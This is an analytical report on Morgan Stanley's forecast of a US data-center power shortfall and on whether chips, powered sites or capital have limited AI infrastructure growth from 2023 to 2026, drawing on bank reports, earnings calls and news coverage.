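EconoTimes' *Morgan Stanley Projects 32-Gigawatt U.S. Data Center Power Gap by 2028* (2026) puts the gap at 32 GW, or 34% of need, and reports that it could widen to about 72 GW in 2029. The difference between 32 and 33 GW is probably due to rounding. Bitcoin mines are on the list because they already have grid connections that an AI company can take over.

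Waggs says the June version left out cuts in customers' demand, so it does not account for flexible connections. The grid could in theory accept 76 GW of new load through such connections, more than twice the gap.

A separate Morgan Stanley report gives a similar figure for 2029 but uses the word "gap" differently. It puts new US demand at 160 GW from 2026 to 2029, according to 财联社's *大摩：美国AI供电缺口或达77GW* (2026). The bank subtracts 21.8 GW for sites under construction that have grid connections, 36.2 GW for spare grid capacity, 22.8 GW for on-site equipment that developers have already bought and 2.8 GW for nuclear power. Morgan Stanley expects more on-site equipment to fill most of the remaining gap of about 77 GW, so the figure is mainly a sales forecast for makers of fuel cells, engines and turbines.

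The two reports also differ on how much the grid can supply. The first finds 27 GW from construction and the grid through 2028, and the second finds 58 GW through 2029. The extra year seems unlikely to explain the whole difference.

### How the gap grew

Morgan Stanley has revised its estimate several times. Longport's *Concerns Behind the AI Boom* gives the bank's November 2025 calculation and the gap it estimated the previous December. *Morgan Stanley sees up to 20% shortage of US power* (2025) adds the gap that remained in the November estimate after on-site power and other quick solutions. The February 2026 figures come from the bank's *Energy Markets Race to Solve the AI Power Bottleneck* (2026).

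| Date of estimate | Power needed through 2028, GW | Gap before on-site and other sources, GW | Gap after them, GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Not reported | 36 | Not reported |
| November 2025 | 69 | 44 | 13 |
| February 2026 | 74 | 49 | Not reported |
| June 2026 | 68 | 38 | 1 (middle case) to 11 (low case) |
| October 2026 | 97 | 70 | 33 |

A later starting date probably explains part of the dip in June, since the June version counts from 2026 and the November version from 2025.

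Morgan Stanley's estimate of the power shortfall jumped between June and October almost entirely because it raised its forecast of how much power AI chips would need. The forecast of power needed rose by 29 GW, while the amount expected to be available from construction and the grid fell by about 3 GW. The contribution from on-site and other sources hardly changed from the middle case in June.

The bank made a smaller revision for the same reason in December 2025. It raised its estimate of the power gap from 44 GW to 47 GW after increasing its estimates of Nvidia's sales, according to *Morgan Stanley names key winners amid growing AI power gap* (2025).

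### What would shrink it

The gap is the difference between two much larger numbers, so small changes in the assumptions have a large effect on it. 李 reports that Morgan Stanley recently cut its figure for the US share of the world's computing from 60% to 55%. If the October estimate uses the lower share, the chips in its forecast would need about 176 GW worldwide. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

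| Change | Power needed, GW | Gap, GW |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97 | 33 |
| Chip sales are 10% lower | 87 | 23 |
| Chip sales are 20% lower | 78 | 14 |
| US share is 50% | 88 | 24 |
| US share is 60% | 106 | 42 |
| On-site and other sources deliver half as much | 97 | 52 |

A 20% fall in chip sales would more than halve the gap, and a fall of about a third would eliminate it. Equal percentage cuts in the power each chip draws would have the same effect. The bank assumes that servers draw their maximum rated power. If their real peaks are 10% lower, the gap falls to 23 GW.

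Moving capacity abroad would close the gap only if the US share fell to about 36%, and 李 cites slow approvals in Europe and political risk in the Middle East as obstacles. BloombergNEF's *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026) finds that grid limits are delaying projects in both Europe and the United States.

More efficient chips would close the gap only if customers bought fewer of them. If new chips did 1.5 times as much work per watt and customers wanted a fixed amount of computing, they would need 65 GW instead of 97, and the gap would almost disappear. If they used the saved power for more computing, the gap would remain. The second outcome is closer to recent experience. Each generation does more work per watt, but each chip also draws more power. Waggs gives the rated power of an eight-chip Nvidia server as 8.4 kilowatts for the H100 and 14.7 for Rubin.

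### Whether anyone could pay for the chips

The power estimate assumes the chips will be bought, but at Bernstein's price, 97 GW of data centers would cost $4.6 trillion. If the four largest cloud companies kept spending $725 billion a year, they would spend $2.2 trillion from 2026 to 2028, some of it in other countries.

Morgan Stanley forecast about $2.9 trillion of data-center spending worldwide through 2028, excluding power. At Bernstein's price, that would pay for 61 GW, while the United States alone has power for 64 GW in the October estimate. On these figures, money would be a slightly tighter limit than power, even if every data center were built in the United States.

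The comparison is rough because the spending forecast seems to predate the boom of 2026, and a gigawatt of Google's or Amazon's own chips costs about half as much as a gigawatt of Nvidia's. Even at that lower price, chips for all 97 GW would cost around $2.3 trillion. The power gap could be as large as Morgan Stanley forecasts only if AI companies raised much more money than they are spending now, used far cheaper hardware, or both.

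In February, Ray Spitzley, who co-heads the bank's energy-transition investment banking, said the industry would need borrowers with strong credit to build all the planned capacity.

### Why the gap cannot appear

The forecast 33 GW shortfall means that the plans for chips and the plans for power cannot both be carried out. It will not appear in metered electricity use, because a chip without power uses none. Either suppliers find more power or customers change their plans, for example by cancelling orders, taking delivery later, sending chips abroad, storing them, or switching off older chips to make room.

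Morgan Stanley expects some customers to delay or cancel orders, with memory, optical parts, analog chips and power-management chips most at risk, according to EconoTimes. Buyers of these parts may already have stocks to use up. The bank also expects companies to postpone custom AI chips before Nvidia's, because it thinks Nvidia's chips produce more output per gigawatt.

Yet the bank sees no material effect on its 2027 profit forecasts for Nvidia or Broadcom, which designs custom chips with Google and others. According to 李, the bank reasons that both companies know fairly well where their chips will go and have already allowed for shortages of land, power and buildings in their sales guidance.

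This is a serious problem for the headline figure, because if chip sales forecasts already allow for scarce power, subtracting the available power counts the same shortage twice. The gap would then mainly reflect sites that the chipmakers' customers had in mind but Morgan Stanley hadn't found. The bank's forecasts may go beyond the companies' guidance, especially for 2028, in which case forecast chip sales would still conflict with the available power. The published accounts don't show which is true.

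The bank's forecast of new capacity also implies a smaller shortfall. EconoTimes' *Morgan Stanley Forecasts 316 GW of Worldwide Data Center IT Capacity* (2026) reports forecast growth of 180 GW worldwide from the end of 2026 to 2030. If 55% of that were in the United States, the country would add about 25 GW of IT power a year, or 30–35 GW including cooling. The bank's other report puts demand at 160 GW, an average of 40 GW a year. Developers would fall 12–25% short of that each year, instead of a third or more.

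In November, Morgan Stanley estimated that about 5 GW of US data-center capacity due in 2028 may open in 2029, according to EconoTimes' *Morgan Stanley Sees Five Gigawatts of U.S. Data Center Capacity Moving* (2026). The bank was responding to investors' fears that the elections would slow construction, and it expected the projects to go ahead.

The slippage is much smaller than the power gap because it is measured against builders' schedules, and many builders schedule only what they think they can power. The two figures can't be added. If all 5 GW lacked electricity, delaying the projects would cut the 2028 gap from 33 GW to 28 GW and leave the 2029 gap unchanged. One large campus could account for much of the slippage. 李 reports that regulators restarted the approval process for transmission to the 1.3 GW Lighthouse campus in Wisconsin, so full power may not arrive until October 2028,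 or spring 2029 at worst.

### China has the opposite problem

Power comes first in these estimates partly because they are about the United States. China has expanded its electricity supply far faster, but US export rules restrict its access to the best accelerators and to high-bandwidth memory. A Chinese developer may therefore have a data center with power but no chips comparable to Nvidia's latest.

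Companies' workarounds point to the same difference. American developers install gas generators, while Chinese companies have rented Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, which would make little sense if they lacked electricity rather than chips. The new US restrictions on these rentals make China's chip shortage worse.

Nvidia's 700,000 unsold H200s would need about 1.2 GW of power, including servers and cooling. Delivering them to China would have added computing there without a new power plant, while another gigawatt of Chinese power would have added little computing.

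China can make up for part of the shortage by using less efficient chips and more electricity, but only as far as its own factories can make enough chips and memory. Morgan Stanley's method would probably show no power gap in China, because few chip sales mean little demand for power. That would be correct, but it would not measure how much computing Chinese companies had gone without.

### Where the forecasts agree

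Forecasts of US data-center power differ widely, mostly because they measure different things. 金融界's *GPU在进场，电还没来* (2026) compares several and warns against subtracting electricity use from capacity. The table adds Moody's estimate, from The Straits Times' *America’s AI boom needs $140b in new power plants, new estimate shows* (2026), and a second BloombergNEF model, from Walton's *BNEF chip-based model pegs US data center demand at 207 GW* (2026).

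| Forecaster | US forecast | Starting point |
|---|---|---|
| Moody's | 45 GW of new power plants through 2030 | Plants that data centers will require |
| US Department of Energy | 74 GW in 2030 | Electricity use, averaged over the year |
| Goldman Sachs | 108 GW in 2030 | Power in actual use |
| BloombergNEF, main model | 118 GW in 2030 | Data-center projects |
| BloombergNEF, chip model | 207 GW in 2033 | Chips |
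| Morgan Stanley | 160 GW added from 2026 to 2029 | Chips |

Converting average power use to capacity removes some of the disagreement between the estimates. If data centers use 70% of their capacity on average, the Energy Department's 74 GW would require about 106 GW of capacity, which is close to BloombergNEF's 118 GW. Goldman's figure would require 154 GW, so the conversion doesn't explain why it differs from the Energy Department's.

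Forecasts that start from chips tend to be higher. In BloombergNEF's main model, the United States reaches 195 GW in 2035, while in its chip model it passes that level in 2033. A forecaster who counts chips includes data centers that nobody has found a site for, which a count of projects leaves out, and then reports the missing sites as a power shortage. 金融界 reports that TrendForce, working back from server shipments, estimates that demand in 2030 will exceed what the grid can deliver by more than 170 GW.

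Epoch's 2024 report, CSIS and Morgan Stanley agree that powered sites will be harder to add than chips in the United States, but the Epoch and CSIS findings are not independent of each other. CSIS took its projection of TSMC's output from Epoch, and both relied on SemiAnalysis for data on existing capacity. None of the three tested whether AI companies could sell enough computing to pay for the capacity the forecasts assume they will build.

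## How the binding constraint shifted from 2023 to 2026

Forecasters have ranked power as the main American limit since 2024, but the companies that make chips and build data centers have named a different limit almost every year. In 2023 they cited a shortage of chips, and by 2025 a shortage of power and finished buildings. In January 2026 they cited chips again, and by autumn executives were again citing power while investors worried about cash. These executives know their own order books and empty data halls better than outside analysts. But most of them also gain if investors or governments believe a particular explanation, so it helps to compare what they said with prices, inventories and factory use at the time.

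### 2023: GPUs and packaging

In its July 2023 annual report, Microsoft added GPUs to the list of supplies its data centers depend on. The list also included buildable land and predictable energy, so the filing doesn't show which Microsoft considered scarcest.

That September, Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said the shortage was in CoWoS packaging rather than in the chips themselves. TSMC could meet about 80% of its customers' demand for packaging, and he expected the shortage to ease in about 18 months.

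Liu's account is credible because he was admitting that his own company was the bottleneck, and his forecast was almost exactly right. Epoch AI's data show that accelerator designers used 99% of CoWoS capacity in the first quarter of 2025, 18 months after he spoke, and about 85% from the next quarter on. H100 rents in late 2023 were also more than twice their level two years later, but this is weaker evidence because a shortage of data halls would have raised rents too.

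Power was already scarce in some places. In the summer of 2022, months before ChatGPT came out, Dominion Energy told developers in part of Northern Virginia that new data centers might wait years for a full connection. Developers could still build elsewhere, whereas GPUs were short everywhere.

### 2024: the first claims that power was next

By mid-2024, some people were saying that power had replaced chips as the limit. Latitude Media's *A year ago, there was a scramble for chips* reports that Brian Janous, a former vice president of energy at Microsoft, said at an event that the biggest constraint was now "absolutely power." John Belizaire, who runs the data-center developer Soluna, called energy the primary bottleneck. Both men were selling solutions to that problem. Janous had just co-founded a company to acquire sites ready to build on, and Soluna puts data centers next to renewable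 power plants.

But according to the same article, Microsoft was objecting to Georgia Power's plans for new gas plants, partly because it thought the utility was overestimating how much electricity data centers would need. Microsoft also had another reason to object, since it wanted more renewable energy, but a company that expected to run out of electricity would be unlikely to call such a forecast too high.

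Chip packaging was still the tighter limit for the industry. TSMC's CoWoS lines were almost full at the end of 2024, while contract rents for H100s had fallen by about a third in a year. If data halls had been the main limit, the extra chips would have gone into storage and done little to lower rents. Power did hold back individual sites, such as xAI's in Memphis, so Janous was right about some projects but probably a year early about the industry.

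### 2025: power and buildings

The large cloud companies came to share this view in 2025. In January, Microsoft's Amy Hood told analysts that the company was short of power and space, and that she expected supply to roughly match demand by the end of June. In July, Amazon's Andy Jassy called power the biggest single constraint, though he said chips and server parts were also short at times. But by October, Microsoft's executives expected the shortage of cloud capacity to last until after June 2026 (Foley, 2025, *Microsoft Q1 FY’26 earnings*).

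The best-known statement came from Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, on a podcast at the start of November. He said he was no longer short of chips and might have some "sitting in inventory that I can't plug in." He said he lacked "warm shells," meaning finished buildings with power, though many people repeated his remark as one about electricity. A new power plant would have helped him only if it supplied a building ready for servers.

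Nadella was describing his own company's chips, so his remark is stronger evidence than a general opinion about the industry. But he did not say how many chips were waiting, and it is normal to have some in stock while crews install racks. Microsoft may also have worsened its shortage by dropping about 2 GW of projects earlier that year.

Other evidence from late 2025 is mixed. Developers were paying extra for on-site gas plants, so they clearly expected a long wait for grid power. Yet H100 contract rents were at their lowest that October. If a shortage of powered buildings had been limiting the whole industry, chips that were already running should have become more valuable, even allowing for their age. Meanwhile, memory makers were selling nearly all the HBM they could make to the largest accelerator designers. Microsoft could therefore have had too many chips even while the industry could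 not have made many more.

On November 19, an analyst asked Nvidia's Jensen Huang whether power, financing, memory or chip factories would be the biggest bottleneck. Huang replied that all of them were constraints and that Nvidia could solve them by planning with its suppliers and partners, according to VectorShift's summary of the call. His answer suggests that chips and memory were still a concern for Nvidia after cloud companies had begun to blame power, though it doesn't help to rank the constraints.

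### Early 2026: silicon again

Two months after Nadella's remark, TSMC's C.C. Wei told analysts nearly the opposite. He had asked large cloud companies whether they would have enough electricity for the chips they wanted. They said they had started planning for power years earlier and that the bottleneck was TSMC's chips.

Sam Altman of OpenAI apparently agreed. According to TBPN Digest's *Chips or energy* (2026), a summary of a technology talk show, he thought chips were the constraint for the moment and energy would probably take over by 2027. The account is secondhand, but naming energy as the current constraint would have done more to help OpenAI get power faster. OpenAI had funded the CSIS report that ranked electricity as the top constraint.

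The digest traces the chip shortage to ASML, a Dutch company and the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. ASML ships about 50 machines a year, at roughly $350 million each, and a leading chip factory needs dozens. Engineers then need 12 to 18 months to reach high yields. A developer with a late grid connection can install gas engines, but a chipmaker has no similar way around a shortage of these machines.

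Prices support Wei and Altman's view. Memory prices jumped in January, and one-year H100 rents rose almost 40% between October and March. A shortage of either chips or data-center halls could have raised rents, but a shortage of halls alone should have made memory cheaper, because AI companies would have had nowhere to use it.

Analysts also began asking about physical components. After the first quarter, one from UBS questioned whether Microsoft could get enough of them for its planned increase in spending. Hood said she was confident in the company's supply chain, according to Barchart's *The Top 5 Analyst Questions From Microsoft’s Q1 Earnings Call*.

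Developers were still preparing for a shortage of sites with power. They ordered about 20 GW of on-site power equipment in the second quarter, mostly for data centers that would open later. Those orders are consistent with Altman's view that chips were the limit in 2026 and energy would be in 2027.

In July, Hood told analysts that demand still exceeded supply, but she did not blame any single input. The transcript from Microsoft (2026) has some useful details about how the company was coping:

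- It had added about a gigawatt of capacity in three months and was on track to double its total in two years.
- In its largest regions, it had cut the time between a GPU's arrival and its first use by nearly half over the past year.
- It had also got more work out of the chips it already had, and customers quickly bought the capacity this freed up.

Customers' quick response shows that demand was not limiting Microsoft that quarter. The faster installation also suggests that many GPUs in those regions now had a powered hall ready, unlike those Nadella described in November. It doesn't show whether Microsoft would have gained more from extra chips or extra halls.

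On the same call, an analyst asked how Microsoft would protect itself if the industry built too much. Hood answered that if demand changed, Microsoft could slow its spending on CPUs and GPUs, which have fairly short lead times. Such short-lived equipment made up about two-thirds of its capital spending that quarter. Nadella joked that everyone was reading about 1873, when a railroad-building boom ended in a financial panic.

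### Late 2026: power, sites and cash

Executives again pointed to power in the autumn, when Huang and Hock Tan, Broadcom's chief executive, both said it was harder to coordinate than chips or memory, according to 李. Nvidia warned in its latest financial report that a shortage of land, power, buildings or capital could limit its future results, according to 卜.

A list of risks in a company filing is weak evidence by itself, because it helps protect the company from lawsuits and lawyers have reason to make it long. Microsoft named land and energy in the same way in 2023, when GPUs were the more urgent problem. Nvidia's $105 billion guarantee in Ohio is better evidence, because it exposes Nvidia to losses to get a site built.

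On October 28, Microsoft's Hood said that some capacity the company had expected from other companies was late. ServerNews' *У неооблачных партнёров Microsoft возникли задержки со строительством ИИ ЦОД* (2026), citing Business Insider, reports that the late suppliers were AI cloud companies and that Microsoft cut its capital-spending forecast for the year by $5 billion. Azure's revenue still beat analysts' forecasts by about $850 million, according to figures in Wheatley's *Microsoft's stock rises on solid earnings and revenue beat* (2026).

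Sites can run late for reasons other than a lack of power. IREN, one of Microsoft's AI cloud suppliers, postponed a revenue target from the end of 2026 to January or February 2027. It said the work was fully funded and blamed a customer's design change and its own suppliers' schedules, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft Reports $45.2 Billion in Capital Spending and Delayed Capacity Deliveries* (2026). IREN did not name the customer, but CNBC reported that Microsoft had asked IREN for better networking equipment, which moved some capacity to the same two months. If Microsoft was the customer, its request caused part of IREN's delay.

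On October 29, Jassy told investors that Amazon was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds and that customers were "gobbling it up" (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). That rate comes to about 2.3 million chips a year, which would use about 4 GW if each chip needed as much power as an H100. Amazon was evidently getting large amounts of both chips and data-center space with power, and the remark doesn't show which it wanted more of.

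Amazon's free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, also turned negative, falling to -$42.4 billion over 12 months from $14.8 billion a year earlier. Jassy said the company could afford its plans, and it expected to spend about $220 billion in 2026 and significantly more in 2027, according to 鲍 (2026), in *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*.

Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent $51.4 billion in the third quarter, or 121% of the cash its operations brought in. It raised about $41 billion by selling shares and notes (Rijo, 2026, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*). To meet its 2026 plan, it would have to spend $63–73 billion in the fourth quarter, at least a fifth more than in the third. Alphabet may have been waiting for deliveries, as Microsoft was, but the spending figures alone can't show that.

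These results show that money was closer to limiting the largest companies than in earlier years. It was probably not limiting them yet, since Alphabet could raise $41 billion in three months and Amazon planned to spend more. Lenders were much warier of smaller companies. Investors also questioned the $50 billion valuation of SB Energy, the developer of the Ohio campus. 卜 reports that SB Energy had contracts for 8.8 GW of computing projects, mostly for OpenAI, but only a small part was under construction and none was operating.

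Components also remained scarce. Intel said shortages of packaging, memory and other parts had held back its shipments, according to EconoTimes' *Alphabet's Capital Spending Outruns Cash Flow as Intel Faces Supply Limits* (2026). Microsoft's sales of devices and Windows licenses fell 22%, and Nadella blamed the high cost of memory and storage for weak PC sales. If AI companies had more chips than they could power, they should have been buying less memory, leaving more for PC makers. But that adjustment could take several months, so the shortage doesn't rule out a growing surplus of AI chips.

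At a semiconductor conference in October, research firms said the limits now extended beyond chips to power, construction speed, immature technology and funding (Liu, 2026, *AI infrastructure faces four hurdles*). The table compares the limits companies most often blamed in each period with other evidence.

| Period | Input most often named | Supporting evidence | Contrary evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
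| 2023 | GPUs, especially their packaging | High H100 rents; packaging eased when TSMC had forecast | Power already short in part of Northern Virginia |
| 2024 | Packaging, with power expected next | CoWoS lines almost full at the end of the year | H100 rents fell by a third; xAI's site lacked grid power |
| 2025 | Power and finished buildings | Microsoft's uninstalled chips; heavy spending on on-site gas | H100 rents at their lowest in October; HBM almost sold out |
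| Early 2026 | Advanced chips and memory | Memory prices and GPU rents rose together | Large orders for on-site power |
| Late 2026 | Power and sites, with growing worry about money | Late deliveries to Microsoft; unsold servers in November | Memory, packaging and advanced logic still short |

### What the speakers stood to gain

Nvidia benefits when people see power as the main limit, because performance per watt is one of its main selling points. Huang mentioned performance per watt in the same answer in which he called everything a constraint. Blaming power also reassures investors that any slowdown in sales would not mean weak demand, and encourages governments to approve power projects faster.

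Tan's similar remark is a little more persuasive, because a power shortage should make Broadcom's chips harder to sell. Morgan Stanley thinks custom chips like Broadcom's produce less output per gigawatt than Nvidia's. But Tan also had to explain Broadcom's forecast to investors, who would accept a lack of power more easily than a lack of customers. In March, Broadcom expected far more than $100 billion of AI revenue in its 2027 fiscal year. In September its forecast was $115 billion, and 李 reports that there was by then limited room to raise it further.

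TSMC has the opposite incentive. When Wei says silicon is the bottleneck, he is defending TSMC's prices and its huge construction budget, but that budget makes being wrong costly for TSMC. Companies that sell turbines, fuel cells or land with a grid connection take less risk when they talk about a power shortage, since it raises the value of what they already own.

Cloud companies have reason to say that demand exceeds supply, because investors want to know that the companies' spending will pay off. The claim is well supported for current demand. Microsoft's extra capacity sold immediately in the spring, and Amazon (2026) reported that its cloud revenue grew 39.3% in a year, the fastest rate in nearly five years.

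The evidence about later demand is weaker. Microsoft turned down an optional 700 megawatts at Nscale's planned Texas campus, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft Passed on Nscale's Texas AI Expansion Option, Reuters Reports* (2026). In November, Bloomberg and CNBC reported that Microsoft was reviewing its relationships with AI cloud companies and might stop using some of them. Microsoft may simply have preferred more reliable suppliers or its own buildings.

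Microsoft's contracted backlog also stopped growing, going from $678 billion at the end of June to $677 billion at the end of September, although it was still 73% higher than a year earlier. New contracts were only just replacing the business the company delivered. One flat quarter could reflect timing, but a company that needs to justify several more years of construction would want its backlog to grow.

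Nadella's remark about idle chips stands out because it was embarrassing. Few chief executives would choose to tell investors that they had bought expensive equipment they could not use, although the remark also helped him argue that the industry was not overbuilding.

### Succession or alternation

One way to read these years is that the industry first ran out of chips, then power, and is now running out of money. People began to worry about these inputs in the same order. TSMC expanded its packaging capacity, cloud companies then complained about power and buildings, and lenders grew cautious only in 2026.

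The constraint did not shift neatly from chips to power to capital. Power was already delaying projects in Virginia before the GPU shortage began, and chips became scarce again within about two months of Microsoft's Satya Nadella saying he had too many. Hyperscalers are still raising their spending, so capital has not replaced power as their limit.

The evidence better fits a constraint that alternates between chips and powered sites, with both usually close to binding. When the supply of one input grows, demand soon absorbs it and the industry reaches the next limit. Packaging capacity grew nearly fivefold in two years, which put more pressure on memory and buildings. As Microsoft and others opened more data halls, they needed more chips to fill them. Companies also order less of the other inputs when they expect one to run short, which keeps supplies closely matched.

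Alternation can also explain how Nadella and Wei could both be right. Nadella was short of buildings that month, while the cloud companies that spoke to Wei were asking for chips for buildings they expected to have later. Different companies may also have been short of different things at the same time.

This reading would be impossible to disprove if it were stretched to mean that everything is always scarce. Some inputs clearly had slack at particular times. The four largest accelerator designers bought only about two-thirds of the world's HBM during 2024, and about 15% of CoWoS capacity was available to others or unused for most of 2025. Credit was easy to get until the middle of 2026. Extra supply of these inputs at those times would probably have added little computing.

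The succession reading is still partly right about the direction of change. Packaging caught up in about 18 months, while a logic factory takes two to three years to build and a grid connection in Virginia can take seven. If demand keeps growing quickly, the inputs that take longest to add should more often be the limit, and in much of the United States the slowest is power. On-site generation weakens this tendency because it lets developers add power about as fast as chipmakers can add factories.

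Credit can tighten or recover within weeks, so capital could become the main limit while chips and sites are still scarce, then stop being one before any new factory or substation opens. In late 2026, Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet could still pay for more computing than their suppliers could deliver, though some smaller companies probably could not.
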